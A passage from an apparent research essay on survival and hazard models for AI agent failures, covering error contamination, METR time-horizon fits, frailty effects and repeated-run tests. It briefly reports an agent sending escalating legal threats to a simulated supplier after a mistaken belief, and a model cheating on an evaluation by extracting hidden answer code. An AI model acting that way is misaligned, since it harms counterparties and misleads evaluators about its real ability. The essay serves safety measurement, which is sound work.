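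These logs are good evidence that an agent can break down before its context window fills, but the low correlation is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. One model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, produces most of the mismatch, and leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.167 to 0.81. The dates are also imperfect measures of breakdown. A run still selling at the message limit is censored, yet it counts as having stopped on its last day. The human player's 67 days "until sales stop", for instance, is the length of the session. Backlund and Petersson also didn't plant any errors, so the runs are consistent with self-conditioning but don't demonstrate it.

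### Clean, contaminated, failed

Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to show how lingering errors could affect the risk of a long run. A run is *clean* before any error enters, *contaminated* while an error persists, and *failed* once the failure is irreversible. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run fails with probability b, returns to clean with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated;
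- a failed run stays failed.

The event is the irreversible failure. Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as illustrative values and did not fit them to any agent.

Suppose first that recovery never happens, so r = 0. A run is still clean after N steps with probability 0.97^N. A contaminated run made its first error at some step and has avoided failure since. Adding up the possible steps for that error gives 1.5 × (0.97^N − 0.95^N). Survival is the sum of the two:

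survival after N steps = 2.5 × 0.97^N − 1.5 × 0.95^N

In a 10-step test, this agent would fail in 5.5% of runs. Extrapolating from that rate with the constant-hazard formula would give a 43% risk of failure over 100 steps, but the risk under the model is 89%.

The forecast is too low because the hazard rises. It is zero at step 1, since a clean run cannot fail directly, then 1.0% at step 10 and 2.8% at step 100, approaching a limit of 3%. The hazard rises because the contaminated share of surviving runs grows from zero to about 60%, even though the risk for each type of run does not increase. Fixed differences between tasks (frailty) make the overall hazard fall over time instead.

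Allowing recovery changes the long-run risk far more than the short-run risk.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Failed by step 10 | Constant-hazard forecast for step 100 | Failed by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 43% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 39% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 28% | 36% |

With r = 0.25, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at each step, so only one contamination in six ends in failure. A clean run has a 3% chance of contamination per step, and a sixth of that is 0.5%, close to the model's exact long-run hazard of 0.46%. The hazard settles within about ten steps, so the simple forecast in the last row is not far off.

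Ten-step tests barely distinguish these agents. To have an 80% chance of telling the first from the last at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need more than 1,200 runs of each. If every run started in the contaminated state, the 10-step failure rates would be 40% and 18%, and about 60 runs of each agent would be enough. This test does not measure q, so it cannot give the run risk on its own, but a tester can estimate q from ordinary short runs by recording every error in them.

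The model assumes that recovery is equally likely however long a run has been contaminated. If further errors strengthen self-conditioning, as the planted-error experiments suggest, r would fall or b would rise with time, and the long-run risk would be higher than in the table. But an agent can still recover after a long delay. At message 245 of one *Vending-Bench* run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out that its products had arrived and went on to sell some.

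### What makes recovery more likely

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested agents starting from a contaminated state. In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by querying tools for the right values. They froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through the task, with a wrong value already in the grid. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then took over from the same point with different versions of the history. The researchers measured the share of the next few unfinished entries that were correct at the end, counting a wrong entry as unfinished.

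The models got 50% of these entries right when the history was left unchanged. A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content. Accuracy fell to 44% when the experimenters rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong value in the grid.

The last result is a reason to doubt that deleting errors from the context always works. Clearing old turns helped in the running-total task, where a mistake existed only in the text. But an agent's mistake may also persist in a file or database, and deleting the record of it then hides a problem that still needs fixing. Knowing about the error may not be enough either, since a note that pointed out the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect.

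Agents often fail to use the evidence they have. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. An agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. In 34 of the 95 runs, an agent retried or changed its plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. This doesn't mean that r is zero, because a sample of failed runs excludes every run in which an agent recovered and succeeded.

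The first error also tends to come early, so it can affect many later steps. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. In three sets of failed runs, the median first mistake came between step 2 and step 15.

### From errors to unsafe actions

These studies all measure ordinary errors, such as wrong sums, unusual tools, lost sales and incorrect entries. For the hazard of a first unsafe action to rise in the same way, such errors would have to make unsafe actions more likely. Wang and colleagues build this into their model, in which a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail. But a real agent might leak a file without making an earlier mistake. If clean runs take a first unsafe action with probability a at each step and contaminated runs with probability b, contamination raises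 the hazard only if b is larger than a. If the two are equal, the hazard is constant no matter how often errors enter or how long they last.

Self-conditioning alone gives little reason to expect b to be larger. A model that continues a pattern of bad arithmetic will produce more bad arithmetic, which is a very different failure from leaking customer records. An error could more plausibly lead to an unsafe act by giving the model a false belief. In one *Vending-Bench* run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock before a delivery arrived and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier daily with worsening threats, ending with one second's notice of "total legal destruction". These threats, which a company would not want its agent to send, followed an ordinary mistake. However, the supplier was simulated, and nobody counted how often runs without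 such a mistake produced threats.

Pakhomov and colleagues come closer to measuring this route in a second experiment, set in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They paused runs just after an agent had changed a database and replaced the confirmation with a false message that nothing had changed. In tasks where the change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% when it saw the true confirmation. These duplicates were harmless because the database was a test one, but the same error could duplicate a real payment. The experimenters, rather than an earlier mistake by the agent, caused the false belief, and repeating the action was a reasonable response to the message. Researchers could measure b directly by running the same design with one of the agent's own mistakes in the history and counting first unsafe actions afterwards. Matching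 runs without the mistake would measure a.

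## The half-life of task success: a constant hazard proposed and revised

If lingering errors made an agent increasingly likely to fail as it worked, its success rate would fall faster on longer tasks than a constant hazard implies. The best-known data on success and task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Analysts first interpreted these data as showing a constant hazard, and later a falling one. The event in these data is failure at a task, most often a software task, and none of the failures caused harm.

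### Fitting a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. One of the shortest of their 170 tasks, at three seconds, is picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length t.

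Each agent then made about eight runs at each task, and each run counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls with length. Both are chosen to make the observed results most likely, with less weight on tasks that are similar to many others in the set. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

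In 2025 the best agent in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide because the task set had few very long tasks. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

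*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. The argument about hazards used the older tasks.

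### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

This is the constant-hazard formula with human-minutes in place of steps and the horizon as the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so it would have a 1.2% chance of failing in each human-minute of a task, however much it had already done. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks.

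Ord explains this by treating a long task as a series of many subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole. Under this model, how one divides the task doesn't change the total risk, so six 10-minute pieces carry the same risk as one 60-minute piece.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also judged the fit by eye, drawing the model's curve over METR's charts for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse. Ord concluded that it fitted "roughly as well overall", with one free parameter instead of two. He did not test the fit formally but said that somebody should.

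The human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, and their success rate was still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to 0.4% by then, after eight half-lives. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives, so the actual mismatch is larger. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart mixes people of different ability.

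### A hazard that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's half-life model. With k below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and at k = 0.7 each doubling of length lowers the hazard per human-minute by 19%. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents, and about 0.37 for humans.

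The refit changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* points out that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains, so a better fit alone would have proved little. Newer models had a lower hazard at all task lengths, but k hardly changed from one generation to the next.

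Two of METR's earlier figures agree with the refit. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the Weibull curve predicts a 22% success rate for people on 12-hour tasks, in line with the chart that the half-life model fit poorly. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times. Under a Weibull curve, ratios of four and six correspond to k of 0.82 and 0.63. Both figures come from much the same runs as the refit, so they aren't independent confirmation, but the pattern was already visible in the published summary.

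The value of k matters most far from the 50% horizon. The last column of this table assumes a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| k | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at the horizon | Success at four times the horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half-life) | 93% | 50% | 6% | 10 minutes |
| 0.7 (typical agent) | 87% | 50% | 16% | 1.7 minutes |
| 0.37 (human) | 74% | 50% | 31% | half a second |

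Someone who knows only an agent's 50% horizon and assumes a constant hazard will be too pessimistic about tasks longer than the horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. At a tenth of the horizon, the failure rate is 13% with k = 0.7, nearly twice the 7% under a constant hazard. The half-second in the last row is shorter than any task in METR's set, so it is an extrapolation far beyond the measured data.

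When k is below 1, the chance of success also depends on how the work is divided. An agent with k = 0.7 and a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one 12-hour task, but only a 23% chance of completing all of twelve separate one-hour tasks, if their outcomes are independent. Under the half-life model, both figures are 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar distinction, treating 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task. Many deployed agents do work of that kind, and their success on long tasks is a poor guide to how often they will complete a day of small ones without a failure.

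### How strongly the data favour one curve

The evidence against a constant hazard is fairly strong, but the evidence for the Weibull curve over METR's own is not. Hamilton compared the two curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which scores how well a curve fits and penalises extra parameters. The Weibull curve scored better for seven AI models and METR's scored better for seven. METR's did slightly better when all the models were analysed together.

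METR (2026) then compared a dozen curve-fitting methods in a note on its modelling assumptions. For each agent, METR left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard curve. The best predictions came from a version of METR's curve in which all agents share one value of β, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between agents is noise. This may help explain a puzzle that Ord reports. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low, human-like k, but its estimated k was close to those of other agents.

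The two curves are hard to tell apart because they nearly coincide where there are data. If both pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons, with k = 0.7 for the Weibull, then at two and a half times the 50% horizon the Weibull curve gives a success rate of 27% and METR's curve gives 31%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is a 30-hour task, about the length of the longest in the older set. At twenty times the 50% horizon, the rates are 0.4% and 7%. The curves also separate on very short tasks. Ord reports that the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length implied by METR's curve, and concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

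This tie has little bearing on whether the hazard falls. METR's curve, read as a survival curve, also has a steadily falling hazard whenever β is 1 or less, which is the case when the 80% horizon is at least four times shorter than the 50% horizon. Neither curve then supports the constant hazard that the half-life assumes.

Errors in the human times are a better reason for caution. METR's note estimates that a researcher's guess at the length of a task falls within a factor of four of the true value only 80% of the time. Such errors put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers k even if the true hazard is constant. The note estimates this effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons move, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull horizons imply a k of about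 0.5 before this correction and about 0.66 after it. Noise may therefore explain part of why k is below 1, though the correction is very uncertain.

A few failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. In a METR analysis, replacing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon, the headline figure, from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon.

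Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether human time measures difficulty evenly. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing METR's linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's. In it, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily below and above that range. No single k can produce this pattern, so a value such as 0.7 is at best an average over ranges of task length in which the hazard behaves differently.

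The human times also leave out failed attempts. In Kwa and colleagues' data on the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 timed human attempts succeeded, and only those determined the recorded lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any one agent's horizon.

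### Failed tasks and unsafe actions

None of these values of k can be used for the hazard of a first unsafe action, partly because failing a task and acting unsafely are different events. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that in 16 of them the agent had given up too early. An agent that gives up has usually harmed nobody, and it can't cause harm later in that run.

An agent can also succeed by doing something it shouldn't. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. If nobody notices the cheating, the run counts as a success, so an agent's measured horizon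 can lengthen because it cheats more.

Human time is also the wrong scale for safety. A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and METR notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. To convert a hazard per human-minute into a hazard per step, we need to know how many steps the agent takes. Even under a constant hazard, a 12-hour horizon means a 0.35% chance of failure per action if such a task takes 200 actions, and 0.035% if it takes 2,000. Human time may be even less closely related to exposure to danger than to the number of steps. An agent could delete the wrong database in seconds, while a proof that takes a mathematician a week might not require access to anything sensitive.

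Finally, each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, whereas the survival curve for the office agent followed the same runs from step to step. Each METR run gives one result, at the end, with no record of when a failed run went wrong. Statisticians call such observations *current status data*, because each subject is inspected only once. They can still be used to estimate a survival curve if the subjects inspected early and late are otherwise alike, but one-hour and ten-hour tasks differ in much more than length. Even tasks of similar length vary widely. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Such differences between tasks (frailty) could by themselves produce a k below 1.

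## Why a falling curve does not prove a falling hazard

If some tasks are riskier than others, the overall hazard can fall even though it stays constant within every task. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates this with a population where 80% of members face a hazard of 0.06 and the rest face 0.01. These numbers could describe 1,000 runs of the office agent, with 800 runs in which it handles confidential files and has a 6% chance of a first leak at every step, and 200 in which it handles ordinary letters and has a 1% chance.

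| Steps completed | Confidential-file runs still clean | Ordinary-letter runs still clean | Overall hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 170 | 156 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 36 | 121 | 2.2% |
| 75 | 8 | 94 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 2 | 73 | 1.1% |

The overall hazard falls by more than three quarters because the risky runs leak first and drop out of the count. A company that saw only the last column might conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works. It might then give the agent 75 harmless warm-up steps before handing over the confidential files, and the agent would still have a 6% chance of leaking them at each step.

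Vaupel and Yashin make the same point about released prisoners, who reoffend less often the longer they have been out. This rate can fall even if each prisoner's risk is constant, because the "incorrigible" soon return to prison and the reformed make up more and more of those still free. Engineers had met the problem earlier. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled failure times suggested a falling failure rate, but each airplane's failures fitted a constant rate.

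The word "frailty" comes from demography. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, showed that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age, because the frailest die first. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give the size of the effect:

change in the overall hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of individual hazards among survivors

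For the office agent, no individual hazard changes, so the first term is zero. The variance at the start is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0004, so the overall hazard initially falls by about 0.04 percentage points per step. Because a variance can't be negative, the overall hazard can rise only if some individual hazards are rising. But it can fall while individual hazards are falling, constant or even rising.

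Survival data alone may not be enough to tell whether individuals differed from the start or changed along the way. *A duality in aging* (1994) reports that models that assume fixed differences between people fit old-age death rates in Sweden as well as models that assume acquired weakness. For agents, the corresponding explanations are that some tasks are harder than others and that errors linger during a run.

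### What one success curve can establish

Zhao applies this argument to METR's time-horizon data, where the event is failure at a task and nobody is harmed. Weibull curves fitted to these data had a shape below 1, which Ord took as evidence that the hazard declines as a task goes on. But the fitted shape describes a curve drawn across many different tasks. To separate it from the hazard within a task, Zhao gives each task a frailty Z, a number that multiplies its hazard throughout. The chance that a run succeeds at a task of length t is then

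success rate on one task = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the shape within a task. Averaging over tasks with different values of Z gives the success curve that METR observes.

This curve gives only a lower bound on k. METR's standard curve with steepness β can come from any k that is at least β, but not from a smaller k. Likewise, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.7 implies only that k is at least 0.7.

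The lower limit on k comes from very short tasks. As tasks get shorter, the failure rate on METR's curve shrinks in proportion to t^β, while the failure rate in any group of tasks with the same positive frailty shrinks in proportion to t^k. If k were smaller than β, the group's failure rate would shrink more slowly, and on short enough tasks this group alone would produce more failures than the curve predicts for all tasks of that length.

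k has no upper limit, because a wide enough spread of frailties can flatten steep individual curves. Any k above β requires a distribution of frailties with an infinite average, but only if METR's curve is extended to arbitrarily short tasks, where nobody has data.

Zhao also simulated agents whose hazard was constant within every task. With enough variation between tasks, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 estimated for most leading agents.

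On METR's curve, β is 1 or less if and only if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, which puts β between 0.77 and 1. The hazard within a task could therefore be constant or rising, and if the ratio is above four, it could also be falling.

A steeper curve would be more informative, because a β above 1 rules out both a constant and a falling hazard in this model. In METR's older data, β was 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, but both values are close to 1 and Zhao reports no uncertainty intervals for them.

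### What a second run of the same task adds

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and how often those runs agree carries information that a single success rate lacks. If two runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does:

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k)

Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent, because (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k = 2 × (t/s)^k. Two successes at length t are therefore exactly as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks:

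chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t

When task length is plotted on a log2 scale, the curve for succeeding in both of two runs is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once. The equivalent single task takes about 1 hour 25 minutes if k = 2 and four hours if k = 0.5.

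The shift reveals k because a steeper within-task hazard requires larger differences between tasks to produce the same overall curve, and those differences make runs of the same task agree more often. In Zhao's example with β = 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2, although the three single-run curves are identical.

In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on chance and predicted difficulty.

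In a Weibull model with shape k, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is shorter than the single-run horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k). That factor is four if the hazard is constant and about seven if k is 0.7. Zhao cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found an average factor of 2.33, which implies a k of about 1.6. METR's newer data give a ratio of 2.39 and nearly the same k. A k of 1.6 would mean that the hazard rises within a task, whereas the Weibull fits suggested that it falls.

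That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together might share a software outage and fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, which would make k look too high. In one of Zhao's examples, an extra correlation of 0.1 raises the estimate from a true value of 2 to about 2.7.
- Frailty multiplies the whole hazard of a task, and long tasks have the same spread of frailties as short ones.
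- The within-task hazard has the Weibull form. This matters for the exact value of k but less for its direction. Zhao proves that if the average hazard never grows as a task goes on, two successes must cost at least a full doubling of task length, whatever the exact shape.
- The choice of tasks does not depend on the results. In another example, dropping the tasks that every model solves or no model solves makes a true k of 1 look like 0.6.
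- The first part of a long task is as hard as the same part would be in a short task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*.

### Are the first steps of a long task harder?

No agent in METR's data does the same task at two lengths. To read k as the shape of the hazard within a task, we therefore have to treat a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a two-hour task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 90% of the long runs get through their first 24 steps and two thirds of those get through the rest, so the hazard is about four times as high in the second half. But every step of the longer tasks might be harder. If 77.5% of runs got through the first half and 77.5% of those got through the second, the agent would also complete 60% of the long tasks, with the same hazard in both halves.

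Results recorded only at the end of a task cannot distinguish these explanations. If success falls as tasks get longer, a single survival curve can always fit the success rates, as though each task were the first part of the next longer one. Zhao proves that no statistical method can get around this. A longer task with a *higher* success rate would contradict the assumption that tasks are nested in this way, but that is not the kind of violation people expect.

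Zhao tested the assumption with four experiments on chains of arithmetic. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The event is the first wrong value, which a program can find because the model must report every value. Runs with no readable answer also count as failures. Each 24-step chain is the first half of a 48-step chain.

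Three experiments used Qwen3-8B and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, both with reasoning switched on. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length. Zhao wrote down the hypotheses and fixed the analysis code before each experiment. These records are public, but Zhao did not deposit them with an outside registry that could confirm their dates.

The table shows how much less often the model got the shared first steps right when they belonged to the longer task. The temperature setting controls how random the model's word choices are.

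| Experiment | Shared steps | Longer task | Drop in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 | 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 | 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 | 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 | 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
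| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 short runs got the first 24 steps right, compared with 573 of 800 long ones. Accuracy was lower in the long version for 65 of the 100 chains, equal for 18 and higher for 17. If length made no difference, accuracy on each chain would be as likely to be higher in the long version as in the short one. Zhao therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random 20,000 times and found that, in every experiment, the resulting average was almost never as large as the real one.

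Qwen's extra errors on the 48-step task came mostly near the end of the 24 steps shared with the shorter task. Under the recommended settings, accuracy over the first six steps was the same at both lengths. Over steps 19 to 24, the failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Self-conditioning on earlier wrong values can't explain the difference, because the comparison counts only first errors.

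A longer task gives the model longer lists of coefficients and requires it to report more values. The third experiment separated these two changes by adding prompts that supplied 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 values. These prompts needed an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so Zhao also tested that sentence with the short lists. Longer lists lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11.5 points, and asking for more values lowered it by 1.3. The extra sentence seemed to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, which is why the total drop was 9.5. Neither the 1.3-point nor the 3.3-point effect was clearly different from zero.

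The longer lists added 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than the amounts usually blamed for long-context problems. They may have made the right entry harder to find, but they also led the model to write 42% more text, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point drop, or 54%. Asking for more values and removing the extra sentence together accounted for another 11.4 points. Some of the drop may reflect the 69 of the 800 longest runs that ended without a readable answer, but counting all 69 as correct still leaves a drop of at least 22.8 points.

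The step records also allow a check on the within-run hazard without a prefix assumption. If the hazard for a chain is constant or falling, its chance of surviving all 48 steps must be at least the square of its chance of surviving the first 24. In the pilot, the average chance of surviving 48 steps was 49.5 points below the average of those squares. For gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison between steps 48 and 96 gave a gap of 13.2 points. The hazard therefore rose from the first half to the second for at least some chains. When Qwen received the second half of a chain as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

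In these experiments, the hazard rose within a run and was also higher at the same step in longer tasks. An analysis of final results alone cannot separate these two effects. Suppose the hazard accumulated by step s of a task with c steps is proportional to s^w × c^v, where w is the shape within a run and v is the effect of task length. At the end of the task s equals c, so the total is proportional to c^(w + v), and the estimated k is w + v. METR's k of 1.6 could therefore come from a constant hazard (w = 1) with a length effect of 0.6, or even a falling hazard (w = 0.8) with a length effect of 0.8.

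We don't know how large the length effect is for real agent tasks. The arithmetic chains are one artificial task, tested on two fairly small models that were not working as agents. A software task that takes a person eight hours may also start with more files and longer instructions than a ten-minute one, but nobody has measured how much harder that makes its first steps.

### METR's runs, analysed again

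Zhao then estimated k separately for each model from METR's two public data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. The estimates compare how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed. In more than 600 combinations of model, release and method, the 95% interval for k was never entirely below 1. The data therefore provide no evidence of a falling hazard, but they do not rule one out, because many of the intervals are wide.

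Some evidence suggests that the hazard rises for the stronger models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the main analysis, the interval for k lay wholly above 1 for all five such models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the single-run curve has a β of 0.61, which looks like a rapidly falling hazard, but the k estimated from repeated runs is 1.9, with an interval from about 1.1 to 3.4.

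The result is less secure when Zhao changes which runs or tasks to include. Comparing only runs from different batches guards against agreement caused by shared outages and similar problems. With this restriction, the intervals for all five models in the older release stayed above 1, but in the newer release this was true for only three of the five models that could be analysed. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 0.95 to 3.6. A direct test showed no extra agreement within batches, but simulations indicated that the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

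The source of the human times matters more. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed, none of the ten strong models in the newer release had an interval for k entirely above 1. Ordinary random errors in the recorded times would bias k downwards, so they can't explain the original finding. A changing mixture of task types might explain it, but Zhao could not identify the cause.

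*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that Zhao discusses, also found corrected shapes above 1. It used the same repeated runs of METR's tasks and a similar assumption about task length, so the agreement mainly supports the statistical correction. Both results could arise if agents' errors compound as they work, or if the hazard is flat but an eight-hour task is more than eight times as hard for agents as a one-hour task.

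### Reading a step-by-step safety log

A safety log that records every step shows when the first unsafe action happened, but the hazard at each step is still calculated only from runs that have had no unsafe action so far. If each scenario appears in the log once, a falling hazard could mean that the agent becomes safer during a run, or that the risky scenarios have already led to unsafe actions and are no longer counted.

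Running each scenario twice helps distinguish these explanations. In the office agent example, the 1,000 runs are now the first runs of 1,000 different scenarios, and 326 of them are still clean after 25 steps. If every scenario had the same constant hazard, about 106 (32.6% of 326) would still be clean after 50 steps. The actual number is 157, so the hazard seems to have fallen.

In the second set of runs, the scenarios with ordinary letters are again much more likely to stay clean. The number of scenarios in which *both* runs are clean after 25 steps is therefore 157, the same as the number of single runs that are clean after 50. We would expect this match if the hazard were constant within each scenario, even though it differs between scenarios. If fewer single runs had stayed clean for 50 steps, the hazard must have risen in some scenarios, and if more had, it must have fallen in some.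 Zhao used the same calculation on the arithmetic chains. It requires only that the two runs be independent once the scenario is fixed.

Repeating a scenario does not remove all selection, because the agent might choose a cautious plan in one run and a reckless one in another. Unsafe acts would come first in the reckless runs, leaving mostly cautious ones, so the hazard for that scenario would fall although neither plan had become safer. Grouping the runs by their early choices would help if the log records those choices.

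The comparison also needs a fair number of unsafe actions. If every scenario has a 2% chance of a leak in each run, both runs will leak in only about 4 of every 10,000 pairs. A few hundred pairs would probably contain no double leak, and might contain none even if some scenarios were several times riskier than others.

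## Survival curves for broken commitments and abandoned answers

When a log records every step, a regression can estimate how the hazard depends on the step number and the conditions of the run. Two studies have done this for language models over many turns. In one, the event is taking a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one, and in the other, it is giving up a correct answer after a user challenges it. Neither event harms anyone, but the same regressions would work for a first unsafe action.

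### A marshmallow test for agents

In a well-known psychology experiment, children could have one marshmallow immediately or wait and receive two. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) turned this into a 20-step game in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each step, which the prompt describes as a minute, the agent must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns two. Eating is the event, and a run in which the agent never eats is censored at the last step.

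The experiment covered 84,540 runs from eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts gave agents different ages (child, adult, senior or none) and different attitudes to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). Some agents could see what others in the same room had done. Some had to question themselves before answering, while for others this was optional. These variations make 64 conditions.

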